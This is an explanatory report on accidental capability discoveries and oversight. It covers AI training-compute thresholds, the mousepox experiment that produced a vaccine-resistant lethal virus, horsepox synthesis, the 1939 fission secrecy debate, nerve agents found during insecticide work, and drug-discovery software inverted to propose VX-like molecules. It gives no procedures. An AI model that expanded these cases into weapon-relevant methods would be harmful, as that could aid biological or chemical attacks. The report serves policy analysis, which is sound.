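# Accidental capability discoveries by small teams and what they imply for AI oversight

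## What is an accidental capability discovery, and how is training compute counted?

An accidental capability discovery gives people, or the machines they build, a new capability that the discoverers did not seek or did not expect to be so large or so dangerous. A new capability is something a person or system could not do before, or could not do at the same cost. There are recorded cases in biology, chemistry and computing, and in some of them one person or a handful of people made the discovery with ordinary equipment. Cases have also begun to appear in artificial intelligence (AI).

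Governments decide which AI developers to watch most closely largely by how much computation went into training a model. To judge whether anyone responsible for oversight would know if a small team came upon a dangerous capability, we need to understand how such accidents happen and how training compute is counted. Here, a small team means one to about twenty people working without the resources of a major lab, and the major labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models.

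### Three kinds of accident

Sometimes researchers discover an effect nobody was looking for. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when he noticed a mysterious glow while repeating another physicist's experiments. Sometimes researchers get the effect they wanted, but it is much larger than they expected. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had spent years looking for materials that would conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In 1986 they found one that began to do so at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, when the record had been 23 since 1973. Within about a year, other groups had passed 90. In other cases, people discover a second use for a familiar tool. Doctors were prescribing minoxidil for high blood pressure when they learned that it regrows hair.

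The X-ray and minoxidil cases are among the 118 examples that Yaqub (2016) gathered in *Serendipity*, starting from the private papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Yaqub sorted them by what the researchers were looking for and what problem their discovery solved. Charles Goodyear, for instance, was looking for heat-resistant rubber and found it only because a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. The investigators who examined soldiers exposed to mustard gas in 1943 wanted to know whether an enemy had bombed them, and their findings led to the beginnings of chemotherapy. The scheme has no category for an effect that researchers were looking for but that turns out to be much larger than they expected. It also covers only beneficial accidents, so anyone concerned with danger has to add both unexpectedly large effects and harmful ones.

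The differences matter for catching a dangerous find early. Nobody tests for an effect that nobody has imagined. When only the size of an effect is surprising, a check on its size might catch it, because the researchers and whoever reviewed their plans were already looking for that kind of effect. A second use for a tool is hard to catch because reviewers may have approved the tool years ago for its first use and have no reason to look again. Tools with both beneficial and harmful uses are called "dual use", and people don't always think of the harmful use first.

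### Accidental, or only surprising to outsiders

People often call a discovery accidental when they mean only that it surprised them. The finders may have been expecting it for years. Take the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, a case that Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, discusses at length. Robin Warren, a pathologist, did come upon bacteria in stomach samples by chance, during everyday work, at a time when doctors believed the stomach to be sterile. The link with ulcers was another matter. Warren and Barry Marshall pursued the bacteria deliberately, and Marshall argued for the link against the settled opinion of the profession. What astonished gastroenterologists was the very thing Marshall had been telling them. (Luck did return once. Attempts to grow the bacteria kept failing until a four-day weekend left a culture alone for five days instead of the usual two.)

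Copeland argues that surprise depends on what a community expects, and that people can call a find "serendipitous" only afterwards, once they know it was worth something. If that is right, people looking back will mistake long, deliberate work for a lucky moment and overlook accidents that came to nothing. In one of the few documented cases of an overlooked accident, two scientists separately noticed the same odd reaction in the ears of their laboratory rabbits. Both thought it curious, but only one followed it far enough to make a discovery. Any oversight system that waits for finders to report their discoveries will also miss the ones that finders don't recognize.

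*Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, found reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. The figure covers celebrated successes and depends on what people chose to report, so it cannot give a rate for dangerous discoveries. The study does suggest keeping the word "accidental" for cases where the finders did not seek the capability or did not foresee its size or danger. The distinction matters because a team that planned a capability knows what it has and could warn somebody, even though a regulator would find a capability planned in private just as unexpected as an accidental one.

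### Counting the operations

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. Each adjustment takes many arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, which are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends distinguishing FLOP, which is a quantity of operations, from FLOP/s, which is a chip's speed in operations per second.

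For language models the usual estimate is short:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. To learn from the error, it calculates how each parameter should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer of the network. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, so learning adds four more, for a total of six.

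Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The shortcut leaves out a small part of the work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared it with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the shortcut counts only the active parameters.

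Training compute depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on, so a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and another with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10²². The smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text.

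The other way to estimate compute ignores the model and counts the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their top speed, and by the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI work, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the typical share for language models at 20% to 60%. Eight H100s, about what fits in a single server, running for thirty days at 40%, therefore come to:

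8 × 2,592,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

At that pace the server performs almost exactly 10²³ operations a year. The table compares this with the two amounts lawmakers have used most, 10²⁵ (from the European Union's AI Act) and 10²⁶ (from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked). It also includes Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for the original transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend.

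| Computation | FLOP | Time on eight H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 37 minutes |
| Eight H100s for a month | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 1 month |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 years |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 100 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380 years |
| US threshold of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years |

The 70-billion-parameter model used 63% of the EU figure and about 6% of the US one. The month on eight chips used less than a thousandth of the EU figure. To reach 10²⁵ in three months, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s at the same 40% utilization; Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. A small team with one server will therefore not train a model of that class from scratch. But the first row shows that an important idea can be demonstrated with very little computation.

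In 2024, Heim assumed a rate of $1.80 an hour for each H100 and called it optimistic. At that rate, the month on eight chips would cost about $10,000 and a run of 10²⁵ operations about $12.6 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

### Why regulators chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives cases above it more scrutiny than those below. Regulators really care about what a model can do, but that is hard to write into a rule. The European Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the capabilities and tasks that make a model "general-purpose", so it settled for training compute, which it called "an imperfect proxy".

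The first advantage of using training compute is that developers can measure it. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, and companies that spend millions on chips already track their use carefully. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, an error that matters little when the categories are a factor of ten apart. An outsider can also check the count based on the model against the count based on the hardware, and a cloud company can see how much computation a customer bought without seeing what the customer built. But regulators still rely on the figures that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

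Training compute can also be calculated before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the planned amount of text, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Erben and colleagues think that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross a compute threshold. That leaves time to tighten security before there is a model to steal.

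The third reason is that a compute threshold exempts small developers. Ten times the compute costs roughly ten times the money, so a high enough threshold covers rich companies but not university groups and start-ups, as regulators intend. The Commission raised its lower threshold, which identifies general-purpose models of any kind, from the figure it first proposed to 10²³ FLOP. It explained that the models below 10²³ among its earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the law should cover.

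Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Across 231 language models that Epoch AI compared, those with more training compute predicted text better, and researchers have found regular "scaling laws" that describe the improvement. The connection is weaker for any single task, which is a problem when the concern is one unexpected skill. Heim therefore treats compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, much as the law classifies vehicles by weight without assuming that every heavy one is dangerous.

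### Upstream models, open weights and inference

Small developers seldom train their own models from nothing, which weakens the case for leaving them alone. Most start from an upstream model, meaning an existing model on which someone else's system or discovery is built, and add a little training of their own. For example, Erben and colleagues estimated that one late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, which researchers built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the upstream model took nearly a hundred thousand times as much. The eight H100s could perform the operations for that late stage in about two days, though a model of that size would not fit in their memory.

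What a small team can do with an upstream model depends on how it gets access. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders send in requests, and the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The team then works on its own machines, where the original developer can't see what it does, and no one can recall the copies. *Predictable serendipity* traces most supposedly lucky discoveries to a powerful new tool and notes that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. Thousands of people receive an open-weight model on the same day, so if one team finds an unexpected capability in it, others may soon find it too.

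Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. It needs only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter for each token. The eight chips that would take 63 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model could, at the same 40% use, run about 59 billion tokens through it in a month, the length of several hundred thousand novels. (Chips usually run well below 40% when they generate text, but even a tenth of that output would equal tens of thousands of novels.) Inference can also make a model more capable, because a model often does better when it works longer on a problem or tries it many times. Capacity for this kind of work is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown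 2.6-fold. Yet every compute threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed applies only to training.

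## What unexpected capabilities have small teams found in biology?

The best-documented accident of this kind in biology began as an attempt to control mice. Australia's mouse population explodes every four years or so, and *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) puts the cost of each plague to the grain industry at about $75 million. Ron Jackson, a virologist at a government-sponsored pest-control centre in Canberra, had been working since 1988 on a virus that would sterilize pests instead of killing them. The government had already tried a lethal virus on rabbits. Released in 1950, it at first killed 99% of the country's rabbits, but the survivors bred, the virus grew milder, and the death rate eventually settled at about 50%.

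Jackson wanted to make a kind of vaccine against pregnancy. A virus would carry a protein from mouse eggs, the immune system would learn to attack that protein, and the female would become infertile. He chose the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that cannot harm people but can wipe out a colony of mice. In January 1998 he and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist at the Australian National University, reported that their virus had sterilized 70% of the females in one strain of laboratory mouse but had failed in two other strains.

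Jackson and Ramshaw next worked with one of those two strains, whose inherited resistance is so strong that the mice survive even the deadliest known natural form of mousepox. They suspected that the mice were destroying the virus before it could deliver the protein, so they altered the virus again, hoping for a stronger reaction against the eggs. On January 21 they gave the new virus to ten mice. Six days later Jackson found the first one dead, and by the end of the month all ten had died.

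The researchers saw at once what this could mean for smallpox. They then asked whether vaccination would have saved the mice, and by November they knew that 60% of vaccinated animals died too. "What have we created here?" Ramshaw said when Jackson told him. The deaths in January were an accident, but the vaccine result came from a deliberate test.

Smallpox had been eradicated about two decades earlier, and countries had stopped vaccinating against it. If anyone released the virus, a new vaccination campaign would be the main defence. An experiment on mice cannot show that a human virus would behave the same way, but the mouse virus and smallpox are closely related, which was reason enough to worry. The six people who signed the resulting paper were a small team, though they had a secure animal laboratory and government support.

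### How deadly was it?

Accounts of the death rates disagree. The abstract of Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues (2001), in the *Journal of Virology*, reported "high mortality" among resistant mice and "significant mortality" among recently vaccinated resistant mice, but gave no percentages. Bob Seamark, who ran the pest-control centre, described the result more starkly in *Cutting edge* (2001). *Dual-use decision making* (Evans 2015) gave figures that are nearly the reverse of Cohen's.

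| Account | Resistant mice, no vaccine | Vaccinated mice |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues (abstract) | "High mortality" | "Significant mortality" |
| Seamark | All died | Normal vaccines did not protect them |
| Cohen | All ten died | 60% died |
| Evans | 60% died | All died |

Cohen's version is more believable because he interviewed the scientists and his order of events matches the abstract, in which the vaccinated mice came from a resistant strain. Evans treats resistant and vaccinated mice as separate groups and appears to have swapped the numbers.

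Ten mice is also a small sample. If the virus killed 70% of such mice, all ten would still die about 3 times in 100 (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so the first experiment does not establish a death rate of 100%. It still shows a very large change, since the researchers had expected no serious harm to any of the mice.

### How accidental was it?

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers submitted their proposal to a biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then to a government committee on genetic manipulation. They pointed out that they might create a virus that suppressed the immune system and killed the mice, but called this unlikely because such mice had resisted mousepox in earlier tests. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment.

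There were other hints. Jackson has said that four earlier papers dealt with poxviruses altered in a similar way, and that this work had already linked the change to greater deadliness in the rabbit virus. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), published the same month as the mousepox paper, called the lethality "not surprising", though it was more doubtful that anyone could soon make a weapon this way. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that another group at Ramshaw's institution argued that the team could have predicted the result and should never have tried the experiment.

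The team wrote its warning before the experiment, so hindsight cannot fully explain why the result looks obvious. The discovery still counts as accidental, because nobody sought a deadlier virus and the people who had considered the possibility thought it unlikely. The reviewers received the right warning together with the applicants' reassurance, and apparently accepted both. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious, since underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. On that view, the judgment that a deadlier virus was unlikely should have led people to ask how bad one would be.

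The vaccine's failure to protect mice worried security experts most, and the Federation's account mentions no advance warning of it. So the first result was a known possibility that the team had discounted, but people seem to have thought of the second only after the first.

Alistair Ramsay, who co-wrote the paper, later told Physiology News that peer review already weeds out most dangerous proposals in publicly funded research. He may be right, but two committees had approved his own experiment.

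### The decision to publish

More than two years passed between the November result and publication. Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues in Australia and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. Both experts understood the implications for biodefence, and neither saw a reason to suppress the results. The head of CSIRO then contacted the Australian government, which did not object because the work had not violated the international treaty against biological weapons. That treaty forbids developing dangerous agents without a peaceful or defensive justification, and controlling mice is a peaceful purpose. Because the treaty judges work by its purpose, it does little to address accidental discoveries.

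The main argument for publishing was that it could help prevent another accident. The government worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what could happen. In press reports that GMWatch's *Killer virus sparks bioweapon fears* reproduces, Jackson likewise said he wanted other scientists to be careful. Seamark's centre chose what he called "total disclosure", with a public awareness campaign alongside the paper. It expected this to anger some scientists, the public and its own sponsors. Seamark thought the decision was right but added that "only time will tell".

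Opponents replied that nobody needed to know how to make smallpox worse. The disagreement is about who would use the information and what they could have worked out for themselves. If the only people likely to misuse a finding are highly skilled, they may already know it, and publishing mostly helps defenders. If there are many less skilled people with bad intentions, even a finding that experts could easily rediscover may give them a step they could not have managed alone. Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome in the mousepox case, a deliberate release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, is so severe that disclosure needs a stronger justification than usual.

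Some experts, however, credit the paper with showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had led a study of engineered weapons for the US government in 1997, told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" to have a real example. Critics had dismissed his warnings as futuristic.

The publicity went badly for the researchers. Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and the magazine prepared a story to coincide with publication. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Jackson thought the story sensationalized the work. CSIRO eventually stopped letting its staff give interviews. This may have discouraged other laboratories from publishing similar results. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus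 stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result and never published it. If even some of these stories are true, the public record undercounts such accidents.

Withholding information about a discovery also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories could test the claims only after they received samples of the bacterium. Their tests showed that the toxin was less novel than the researchers had thought and that existing antitoxins did neutralize it.

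### Recombinant DNA and horsepox

The mousepox team looked for advice after its experiment, but a generation earlier the scientists who first combined DNA from different species had stopped before carrying out one of theirs. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

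By 1973 other researchers had shown that bacteria could copy foreign genes, and the worry spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

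These researchers had sought the new capability for years but had overlooked a possible danger. They took it seriously because a colleague outside the project asked about it. The pause was easier to arrange than it would be today, since few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another.

In January 2018 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, published an account of recreating the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Scientists believe the virus no longer exists in nature. A drug company funded the project, which reportedly cost about $100,000, in the hope of a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the work brought the re-creation of smallpox closer.

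The team made the virus deliberately, but the work surprised the people responsible for oversight. An advisory committee of the World Health Organization heard about the project in November 2016, when the virus already existed. The committee noted that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. An overseer watching only for accidents, or only for large budgets, would have had no reason to look at it.

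### From experiments of concern to a list of fifteen

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some American commentators argued that papers such as the mousepox one gave terrorists a blueprint. According to a UK Parliament briefing, that argument led to a report from the US National Research Council and the creation of a federal advisory board on biosecurity in 2004.

The 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that deserved review before they began. The first was any experiment that would show how to make a human or animal vaccine ineffective, and another was any that would make a disease-causing microbe more harmful. The mousepox work did both, and it qualified even though the virus infected only mice, because the report defined these experiments by their results.

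According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the advisory board built on these categories, but most scientists took little interest until 2011. That year, two laboratories reported that they had modified a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The board first recommended withholding the details. In March 2012, its members learned that the government could not share the details only with those who needed them, so the choice was to publish everything or nothing. They backed publishing both papers, one unanimously and the other by a split vote.

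The US government released its first policy on such research that same month. It covered research that the government paid for or carried out, if the work fell into one of seven categories of experiment and involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins. The categories differed slightly from the seven named in 2004, and the list of agents and toxins was a new condition. The list included both forms of the smallpox virus but not the mousepox virus. The table shows how the three conditions apply to the cases above.

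| Case | Agent on the 2012 list? | Effect of a kind the policy named? | US government funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox (1998) | No | Yes | No |
| Horsepox (2016) | No | Only if the agent was listed | No |
| Bird flu (2011) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The policy therefore covered the bird flu experiments that had just caused an uproar, but not the mousepox experiment that had started the debate. It would not have covered an identical mousepox project even in an American laboratory with federal money. The horsepox entry is particularly odd because one of the seven categories was the re-creation of extinct agents, but only those already on the list.

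Jackson could work with mousepox partly because it cannot harm people, and for the same reason the virus was not on a list of agents that threaten people, livestock or crops. The danger was in what people could learn from the experiment about smallpox, a related virus. A list of agents is a proxy for danger, much as training compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do, and it can miss a dangerous discovery made with a harmless agent.

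A list is still useful because researchers can quickly tell whether it covers their work. Lewis and colleagues accept that regulated activities need clear lines, though they warn that hazardous work can easily fall outside them. The alternative is to have someone judge each experiment, which Imperiale and Casadevall think journal editors and local biosafety committees are not able to do. They proposed a national board with security expertise instead. The example of the two Australian committees supports their doubts about local review, although one of those committees was national.

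Adding mousepox to the list would not have settled the matter either. A companion policy for research institutions, issued in 2014, covered work that produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce one of the seven effects. Before the mousepox experiment, reviewers would have had to decide whether an outcome the applicants called unlikely could reasonably be expected. After the first ten mice died, the work would clearly have been covered. A rule requiring the team to report back at that point would have brought in reviewers up to ten months before the vaccine result.

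### The policy since 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office published a replacement, to take effect a year later. It extended the list from 15 agents to all those on the main federal register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, plus many others that cause serious human disease. It also required stricter review of work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A virus that infects only mice would probably still not have been covered, because the new criteria depended mostly on the threat an agent poses to people.

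President Trump signed an executive order on biological research on May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. The order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was ready. Its definition doesn't list specific agents, but covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including defeating a vaccine and re-creating an extinct agent. The word "achieves" means that unintended results can count. Both the mousepox and horsepox experiments could meet this definition, leaving aside whether they had federal funding.

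The order also asked for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had largely not covered. It gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

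## What unexpected capabilities have small teams found in chemistry?

The mousepox team had to decide whether to publish a finding that others might turn into a weapon. Physicists had argued over the same choice in 1939, after a discovery by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin. They had been bombarding uranium with neutrons, uncharged particles from the nuclei of atoms, and expected to produce elements about as heavy as uranium. In December 1938 they found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The split released tens of millions of times as much energy as an atom gives off when it burns.

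None of the four had been looking for a source of energy or a weapon, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about one since 1933. He had realized that if a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, those could make other nuclei do the same, in a chain reaction. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard acted on this idea.

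Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Some suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

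### The failed pact of 1939

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi, who doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, replied, "Nuts!" Szilard remembered that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. The mousepox researchers and their reviewers later treated an unlikely danger much as Fermi had.

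On February 2 Szilard made a tentative first approach to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He called his letter "merely a precaution" and promised to cable if the Americans decided to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported that fission releases neutrons.

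Szilard's and Fermi's groups had just found the same thing. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, quotes Szilard recalling his thought that night that "the world was headed for grief". The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding them back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

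Then they learned that the French had already published. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Many neutrons escape or hit something else, so the exact number released mattered. The Columbia group estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

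On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who came first but delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington that was also studying fission promised to withhold future papers. The organizers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission would make a bomb or that anyone could keep it secret, agreed to take part.

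Joliot refused, and accounts of his reasons differ. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter. In their cable, the French called the plan very reasonable but too late, because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot still chose to publish. Later in April, Joliot wrote that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that others were working on it and that the press had already explained how much energy was involved. He gave these as his only reasons.

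Decades later, his colleagues recalled that they had also feared losing credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power, and had doubted that a pact proposed by two refugees would hold. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Joliot's letter is better evidence than such late memories, but he had little reason to mention rivalry to the man he had just turned down.

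The French estimate of three to four neutrons per split appeared on April 22. It was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote separately to their education ministry and War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes.

Only the Paris and Columbia groups were trying to measure these neutrons, though both Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do so. The French therefore risked less by waiting than they thought, at least for a few months. It is harder to say whether a few months would have mattered, since the discovery of fission was already public and German physicists could have made the measurement later.

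### What changed in 1940

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but the United States was neutral and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to intervene. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

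Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Next he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that ordinary carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but this time a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the episode suggests that withholding a later result can still matter after the original discovery is public.

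Two other papers showed how hard it was for authors to judge their own work. In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could also split. Turner had not realized that this pointed to the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication. In June two Berkeley scientists, who had not seen any connection with fission, published an experiment confirming the first step of Turner's prediction.

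Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee would hold back the sensitive ones and show them only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with the original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, without government participation.

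Breit probably succeeded because of the war. German troops were defeating France as he wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Breit also had the standing of a national scientific body behind him, which Szilard had lacked. The involvement of editors and the protection of authors' claims to priority can't explain Breit's success, because the plan of 1939 had included both.

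### Insecticides that became nerve agents

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for new insecticides at the chemical company IG Farben, made a compound that was extraordinarily poisonous to people. He called it tabun. A Nazi decree required inventors to report anything with military potential. According to Jeffrey Lockwood, who has written a history of insects as weapons of war, Schrader sent his findings to the army's weapons office in Berlin. Szilard, in the same period, was trying to keep a discovery from governments that might misuse it.

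The army had Schrader demonstrate tabun on animals. Tabun killed within minutes, whereas the gases of the First World War took hours. The military then gave him a new laboratory with the best equipment, and in 1938 he discovered sarin, which army tests found to be ten times as toxic as tabun. From 1942 a factory near Breslau made tabun and filled shells with it, and concentration camp prisoners were forced to do some of the dangerous work. British and American intelligence could have discovered the programme earlier but did not recognize the evidence until Germany's defeat.

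The search for insecticides led to nerve agents because both disable an enzyme that insects and people need to switch off signals between nerves. The Germans understood this only late in the Second World War, years after they discovered the weapon.

The decree brought an accidental discovery to the government's attention soon after it happened, which biological oversight failed to do in the mousepox case. It did not rely on a list of dangerous compounds, and it applied to projects of any size. But the officials who received the report wanted new weapons, which shows that the safety of a reporting requirement depends on who receives the reports.

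Something similar happened in Britain after the war. The Open University's *What are nerve agents and what do they do* traces the agent VX to an Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) laboratory in 1952. VX was too toxic for farming, and went first to Porton Down, the British government's chemical weapons research centre, and later to the United States. Discover's *VX Nerve Agent* describes a family of compounds that chemists at ICI and another company, Sandoz, found that year. ICI began selling one as an insecticide in 1954 and withdrew it in 1958 because it was too toxic. British military scientists had also noticed the family's toxicity.

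In 1968 VX escaped from a US Army proving ground in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The Open University puts the number at more than 3,000 and Discover at 6,000.

The British discovery was less surprising than Schrader's because the Allies already knew what the Germans had made. Chemists in both countries were looking for poisons and found stronger ones than they wanted. They worked for very large companies, so these are not pure examples of small teams working alone. Still, they made the discoveries in laboratories, and large resources became important only when governments wanted to produce the compounds in quantity.

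### Forty thousand molecules on an old Mac

In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them by their predicted effects. The company normally uses toxicity predictions to avoid harmful molecules.

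Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried looking for harmful molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

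The two men were uneasy and wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow the list further or make any of the molecules. They presented the work at the conference, published a commentary with two co-authors in March 2022, and briefed the White House science office.

The researchers meant to test for misuse, so their result was not an accident in the way Schrader's was. But they had not expected it to be so easy, and they had not known they had this capability until the invitation from outsiders arrived. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They explained that people in their field receive no training in such risks and that nobody requires them to consider misuse. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different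 from something we had done before".

Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubted that this was much of a discovery. He argued that almost anyone who has used such software to design drugs knows that it can search for toxicity as easily as avoid it. That may be true of people who stop to think about it, but it does not contradict the team's account, because people can know how a tool works without asking what else it could do.

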